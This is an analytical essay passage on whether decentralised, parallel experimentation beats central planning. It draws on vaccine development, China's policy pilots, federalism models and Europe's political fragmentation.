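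American regulators authorised two mRNA vaccines, from Pfizer with BioNTech and from Moderna, in December 2020, and Johnson & Johnson's viral-vector vaccine the following February. They didn't authorise Novavax's protein vaccine until July 2022. AstraZeneca's vaccine was important in other countries, but Americans never used it, and the vaccine from Sanofi and GSK came too late to matter much. Before the pandemic, protein vaccines had a much longer record than mRNA, which had never produced an approved vaccine. If officials had backed only the established technology, Americans might have waited about a year and a half longer for a vaccine.

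But the six trials were less independent than they looked, because all of them targeted the same part of the virus, the spike protein. If it had been a poor target, they would probably have failed together. One of the seven vaccines the British government ordered was made from the whole inactivated virus, and Chinese firms developed others of that kind. So having several governments added variety that the American list lacked.

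The programme wasn't purely central either. Officials chose the candidates and carried much of the financial risk, while rival companies designed and tested the vaccines. Pfizer took no American money for development, only a large advance order. The programme is good evidence that a government can pay for parallel trials when speed matters, but weaker evidence that it could have come up with the ideas itself.

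### One budget and one set of blind spots

A planner can order only the trials that somebody has thought of and that the planner thinks worth trying. Katalin Karikó, whose research with Drew Weissman made the mRNA vaccines possible, repeatedly failed to win grants for it in the 1990s, and her university demoted her. Those refusals did not bind other funders, so companies could later develop the technology with a great deal of private money and some public help. The Pentagon's research agency, for example, offered Moderna up to $25 million in 2013.

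Something similar happened inside the bomb project. The physicist Philip Abelson worked on thermal diffusion for the US Navy, largely cut off from the Army's project, whose advisers had given the method little support. In 1944 the Army's scientists realised that thermal diffusion could supply slightly enriched uranium to their struggling electromagnetic plant, and they quickly built a factory for it. The military had kept work on the method going only because the Navy's hierarchy was separate from the Army's.

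Ellerman suggests another reason why a single organisation may try too few approaches. Large, proud organisations like to name one official best approach, because funding several makes them look as if they don't know what they are doing. A planner may understand the mathematics of parallel trials and still find it embarrassing to act on.

A single authority can also stop every trial at once. Suppose each trial has a 0.2 chance of succeeding if it runs to the end, but each funder has a 0.2 chance of losing interest or money and cancelling everything it supports. The table compares one funder that pays for all the trials with separate funders that each pay for one and decide independently.

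| Trials | Chance of a success with one funder | With separate funders |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| 30 | 0.80 | 0.99 |

With one funder, the chance can't exceed 0.8, however many trials it orders. Separate funders avoid this ceiling only if they don't all cancel together, but private investors often cancel at the same time. A stock-market crash can stop many companies' research in the same month, while a government carries on borrowing. So this reply supports having many independent sources of money, which a market doesn't always provide.

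### Where China put its pilots

China offers a larger test, because its central government has tried hundreds of policies in selected places before deciding whether to apply them nationwide. *Experimentation under Hierarchy* (Heilmann 2008) describes a system that permits local initiative but leaves final control with the central government. *Policy Experimentation in China* (Wang and Yang 2021) covers 633 experiments that central ministries and commissions started between 1980 and 2020. About 54 per cent became national policy and the others lapsed, so the government was willing to drop a policy after trying it.

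China's central government was less good at choosing where to test policies. In 80.7 per cent of the experiments, the pilot places were richer on average than the places left out, although the commission that guides national reform had asked for representative sites. For example, the five cities and two provinces in the carbon emission trading pilot that the government launched in 2011 were among the most developed places in the country.

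Wang and Yang trace nearly half of this bias to the incentives of officials. Local leaders who took part in a successful pilot were 22.3 per cent more likely to win promotion. When a new minister had once worked in a province, the ministry assigned that province 28.8 per cent more pilots. Local governments also made special efforts during the trial, spending about 5 per cent more on the policy area concerned. Places that adopted the policy after it went national did not spend more.

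The central government seems to have corrected for little of this. Wang and Yang looked at pilot counties that received unexpected income from land sales unrelated to the policy on trial. If a county's land income doubled this way, the policy became 2.9 percentage points more likely to go national.

Once policies went national, their effect on local economic growth was 74 per cent smaller on average than in the pilots. A policy that seemed to add one percentage point to growth in its pilot would add only about a quarter of a point elsewhere. Some of this drop would have occurred without any politics, because policies chosen for good results tend to have been lucky in their trials. But the people running these pilots also had reason to push the results up.

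*Fixed Effects as Generated Regressors* (2026), an econometric study that uses one of these pilots as its example, defends the government's choice of pilot places. It points out that Beijing usually sets the aim and leaves the details to those places, so it makes sense to pick ones that are good at working out details others can use. This is a fair defence of pilots as a way to invent policies, but it doesn't make them a better measure of how well the policies will work elsewhere. Wang and Yang also found that the bias was slightly stronger in experiments run by a single ministry than in more complex ones, where administrative skill should matter more.

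Choosing better trial sites could correct some of the mistakes. One reform gave county governments more control over their finances. It began mainly in rich counties, where it helped growth, and later spread to poorer ones, where it did harm. Wang and Yang estimate that across the whole country the gains and losses would have cancelled out. More than a thousand counties took part, many of them poor, and the government did not make the reform national.

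### What the hierarchy left alone

Heilmann describes how, from 1978 to the mid-1990s, China experimented repeatedly with bonuses, budgets and company structures in state-owned enterprises but left the firms' political protection and privileged access to money in place. These experiments could not show what would happen without that protection. Heilmann thinks they still changed the habits and beliefs of managers and officials, and so prepared the way for broader reforms after the Asian financial crisis. In another article, *Policy Experimentation in China's Economic Rise*, Heilmann reports that experiments worked well where political elites could gain from new businesses, but largely failed to provide social goods.

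Many of China's trials began locally, without an order from Beijing. Luo, Wang and Yang (2025), in *Laboratories of Autocracy*, traced 115,679 policies through 3.7 million documents from the central and local governments. Of the policies city-level governments carried out between 2004 and 2020, 82 per cent had started locally, and about three-quarters of those spread without explicit action by the centre. Chen, Li and Zhu (2024), in *Bottom-Up Institutional Change and Growth in China*, found that the counties that adopted such reforms early were typically far from the centre of political power, so their officials could take risks with less supervision.

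China had many varied trials without much political liberty, which supports the objection in one way. The local officials were not free citizens, and the ruling party controlled their careers. But China's experience also suggests that the system worked partly because the centre didn't plan everything.

The centre then changed what it rewarded. Luo and colleagues found that before 2013 officials who pioneered policies were more likely to win promotion, and that afterwards promotion went to those who most actively carried out central policies. The share of top-down policies in local programmes rose by 40 per cent, or by about 30 per cent according to a later summary by Luo, Wang and Yang (2026). The number of new central pilots nearly halved from its peak of 76 in 2013 by 2020. This one change at the top affected officials throughout the country, although nobody abolished local experiments.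 *Policy Experimentation under Pressure in Contemporary China* disputes that experimentation has necessarily declined, and argues from two city-level cases that it has turned from a choice into an obligation. Officials who must experiment may still run trials, though perhaps safer ones.

Under decentralisation, local leaders competing for the same promotions were reluctant to copy one another, because copying a policy helped the rival who had invented it. Central orders removed that worry but led to mistakes such as wind farms in provinces with little wind. In the 2026 summary, Luo and colleagues estimate that the losses from centralisation were more than four times the gains, with about 400 billion yuan of lost output. This rough estimate covers industrial policies and leaves out other possible benefits of central control, such as economies of scale.

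### Planned and laissez-faire polycentricity

Someone who wants trials mainly for what they teach might conclude that China's pilots needed better planning rather than less. Manor's University of Maryland dissertation, *Essays on the Epistemology of Polycentricity and Democracy* (2023), develops this idea for polycentric societies, which have many independent centres of decision. Under "laissez-faire polycentricity", people may found any community whose members consent, and may join or leave communities unless a contract prevents them. "Planned polycentricity" restricts one or both of these freedoms. For example, Americans can move between states, but they can't create a new state at will or take an existing one out of the union.

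The same philosophers often defend such societies both on moral grounds and as a way to learn. Manor argues that the two defences support different institutions. Respecting people's rights and consciences calls for leaving them free to form the communities they want, while learning which rules work calls for somebody to control the trials enough to make the results comparable.

Suppose ten towns choose to lengthen the school day and their pupils' marks improve. The marks may have improved because parents in those towns were already keener on education. This explanation would be much less likely if a planner had picked the towns at random. The Chinese evidence supports Manor, because pilot sites were more representative when the central government assigned them than when local governments volunteered.

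Manor also argues that a society should put more resources into theories it thinks likely to be right. If it gives one theory a 0.8 chance and another a 0.1 chance, it may restrict trials of the second. If it knows all the theories but can't judge their chances, it should divide its resources evenly. The case for laissez-faire is stronger when people don't yet know what the options are, because somebody may invent a new one.

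This argument is less convincing than the one about comparable results. Once several communities are testing the favourite theory, another test of it may add much less than a first test of the outsider. Manor allows for such diminishing returns in a note. The planner's estimates may also be wrong, and if the planner gives a theory a 0.1 chance when it deserves 0.5, restricting tests of it may prevent people from finding the evidence that would have corrected the mistake. The planner can also hardly know that the list of options is complete.

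A second essay in the dissertation gives freedom a larger role in learning. Living under unusual rules can change how people see the world and give them ideas that nobody had before. Manor thinks freely formed communities that differ in unplanned ways are better for producing such ideas. Planning would then be better for comparing arrangements that people already know, but not for finding new ones.

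### States as laboratories

Federal countries divide the power to experiment among governments. In 1932 the US Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that required anyone making ice for sale to get a licence, which officials could refuse if existing companies already met the demand. Justice Louis Brandeis dissented, arguing that "a single courageous state may, if its citizens choose, serve as a laboratory" without putting the rest of the country at risk. He was defending a state's power to experiment by limiting its citizens' freedom to compete.

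Susan Rose-Ackerman doubted that states would experiment enough. In *Risk Taking and Reelection* (1980), she argued that politicians who want to keep their jobs often prefer to let another state go first and then copy what works. They free ride to avoid risking votes as well as money. Suppose a governor expects 53 per cent of the vote, and a new policy is equally likely to add or subtract five points. Trying it cuts her chance of re-election from near certainty to a half. A governor who expects 47 per cent has good reason to try it, so the boldest trials may come from politicians who are about to lose, whether or not their ideas are good.

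Steven Callander and Bård Harstad's *Experimentation in Federal Systems* (2015) also lets states choose which policy to try. In its model, states have different ideal policies. One state can copy another's success, but a policy is worth less to a state the further it is from that state's ideal.

In an invented example, two states have ideal policies one unit apart. A policy that works is worth £10 million to a state, minus £1 million times the square of its distance from that state's ideal. A trial costs £2.9 million and works half the time. If one state is testing its own ideal, the other can copy a success and gain £9 million. A trial of its own would then add only £2.75 million on average, which is less than it costs, so the second state prefers to wait.

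Suppose each state instead tests a policy 0.4 units beyond its own ideal, on the side away from the other. A copied success is then worth only £8.04 million, so running its own trial adds £2.91 million for each state, and both run one. By making its policy less attractive to copy, each state pushes the other to run its own trial. If someone made them test policies a third of a unit towards each other, each would average £4.4 million after costs instead of £4.0 million.

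The states in Callander and Harstad's model choose policies that are too different, whereas Dasgupta and Maskin's competing research teams chose projects that were too alike. Callander and Harstad propose that the central government let the states experiment and then impose one of the successful policies on all of them. Each state then has a reason to choose a policy the others could accept, because that makes its own more likely to be selected. This helps only if one policy can suit all the states reasonably well and the government waits for the trials to finish.

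Actual states don't behave exactly as either theory predicts. Craig Volden found in 2006 that American states tended to copy children's health insurance programmes from states that had succeeded in insuring more poor children. Luo and colleagues cite other American research finding that party divisions hindered the spread of policies. Wang and Yang suggest that officials in China may experiment too much rather than free ride, because experiments help their careers.

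### Europe's many rulers

Some historians extend the argument to whole civilisations. After Rome fell, no state again ruled most of Europe's people, whereas China repeatedly reunified under a single empire. In *A Culture of Growth* (2016), Joel Mokyr argues that Europe's division protected new ideas, because a thinker in trouble with one ruler could move to another's lands. Walter Scheidel, in *Escape from Rome* (2019), argues that the failure to rebuild a European empire opened the way to modern economic growth.

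A single emperor of Europe, even with the best advisers, might never have sent Columbus across the Atlantic. The king of Portugal turned him down, and the Spanish monarchs' advisers did too at first, though the monarchs later agreed to pay for his voyage. The experts had good reason to object, because Columbus had badly underestimated the distance to Asia. He survived because an unexpected continent lay in the way. In China, by contrast, the Ming court sponsored Zheng He's fleets from 1405 and ended the voyages in the 1430s, and no rival Chinese court could continue them. The comparison is imperfect, because Zheng He's voyages were mainly displays of imperial power, and Chinese merchants went on trading by sea. Columbus's arrival was also not a success for the people who already lived in the Americas.

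Mokyr does not think division was enough by itself. European scholars also wrote to one another across borders, read one another's books and argued over the same questions. Rulers could suppress an idea in one place but not everywhere, and a good idea could still spread. These scholars resembled the partly connected groups that did well in the remedy game.

*The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (2023), by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, Mark Koyama, Youhong Lin and Tuan-Hwee Sng, tests a geographical explanation for why Europe was divided. Its computer model divides the map into small cells, each starting as a separate state. Neighbouring states fight, winners absorb losers, and mountains and other difficult terrain make conquest harder. In the simulations, China tends to unite and Europe tends to stay divided. Terrain alone is enough to produce this difference, but so is the pattern of fertile land,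 because northern China has a large productive core from which a state can expand.

The model makes it less likely that Europe was divided *because* it was already more inventive. It doesn't show that division caused inventions, since it simulates fighting between states but not invention. Geography could also have affected growth in other ways. In *The Great Divergence* (2000), Kenneth Pomeranz argues that the richest parts of China were about as prosperous as the richest parts of Europe until the eighteenth century, and that Britain then pulled ahead because of accessible coal and the resources of the Americas.

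Other places and periods fit the theory poorly. India was divided for much of its history and did not industrialise first. Europe was divided for many centuries before its economy began to grow quickly. China made some of its greatest advances, including movable type and the navigational compass, under the Song dynasty, which ruled most of the Chinese heartland. Defenders can reply that the Song faced strong rival states on their borders, but the theory is hard to test if the same dynasty can be counted as either united or divided.

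Division also meant war. The Thirty Years' War of 1618 to 1648 killed perhaps a fifth or more of the people of the Holy Roman Empire. Rival states paid for separate armies, taxed trade at their borders and fought for colonies abroad. War may have improved ships and guns, but most of the dead had not chosen to take part in a trial. But unity was not always safer. The Taiping rebellion of 1850 to 1864 took place inside a single Chinese empire and killed 20 million people or more.

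With so few civilisations to compare, even a perfect match between political division and early industrialisation would prove little. Imagine four large regions, two divided and two united. If division made no difference, the chance that a divided region would industrialise first would be one half. If division made a region twice as likely as a united one to be first, the chance would be two-thirds. Someone who thought these two theories equally likely should therefore raise the probability of the second only from 0.50 to about 0.57 after learning that a divided region came first. Later industrial countries add few independent cases, because they could copy the earlier ones.

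A single case can still disprove a claim that something never happens. The bomb project shows that one government can run several different approaches at once, and Columbus's voyage shows that a second sponsor can fund a trial that the first refused. Neither case shows how often this happens, and people remember both partly because they succeeded. Comparisons within Europe provide more cases. In *Creativity over Time and Space* (2022), Michele Serafinelli and Guido Tabellini studied thousands of notable Europeans born between the eleventh and nineteenth centuries. They found that cities attracted and produced more creative people after gaining institutions that protected economic and political freedom. But these institutions weren't assigned at random, so the cities that gained them may have differed from the others in ways that also encouraged creative work.
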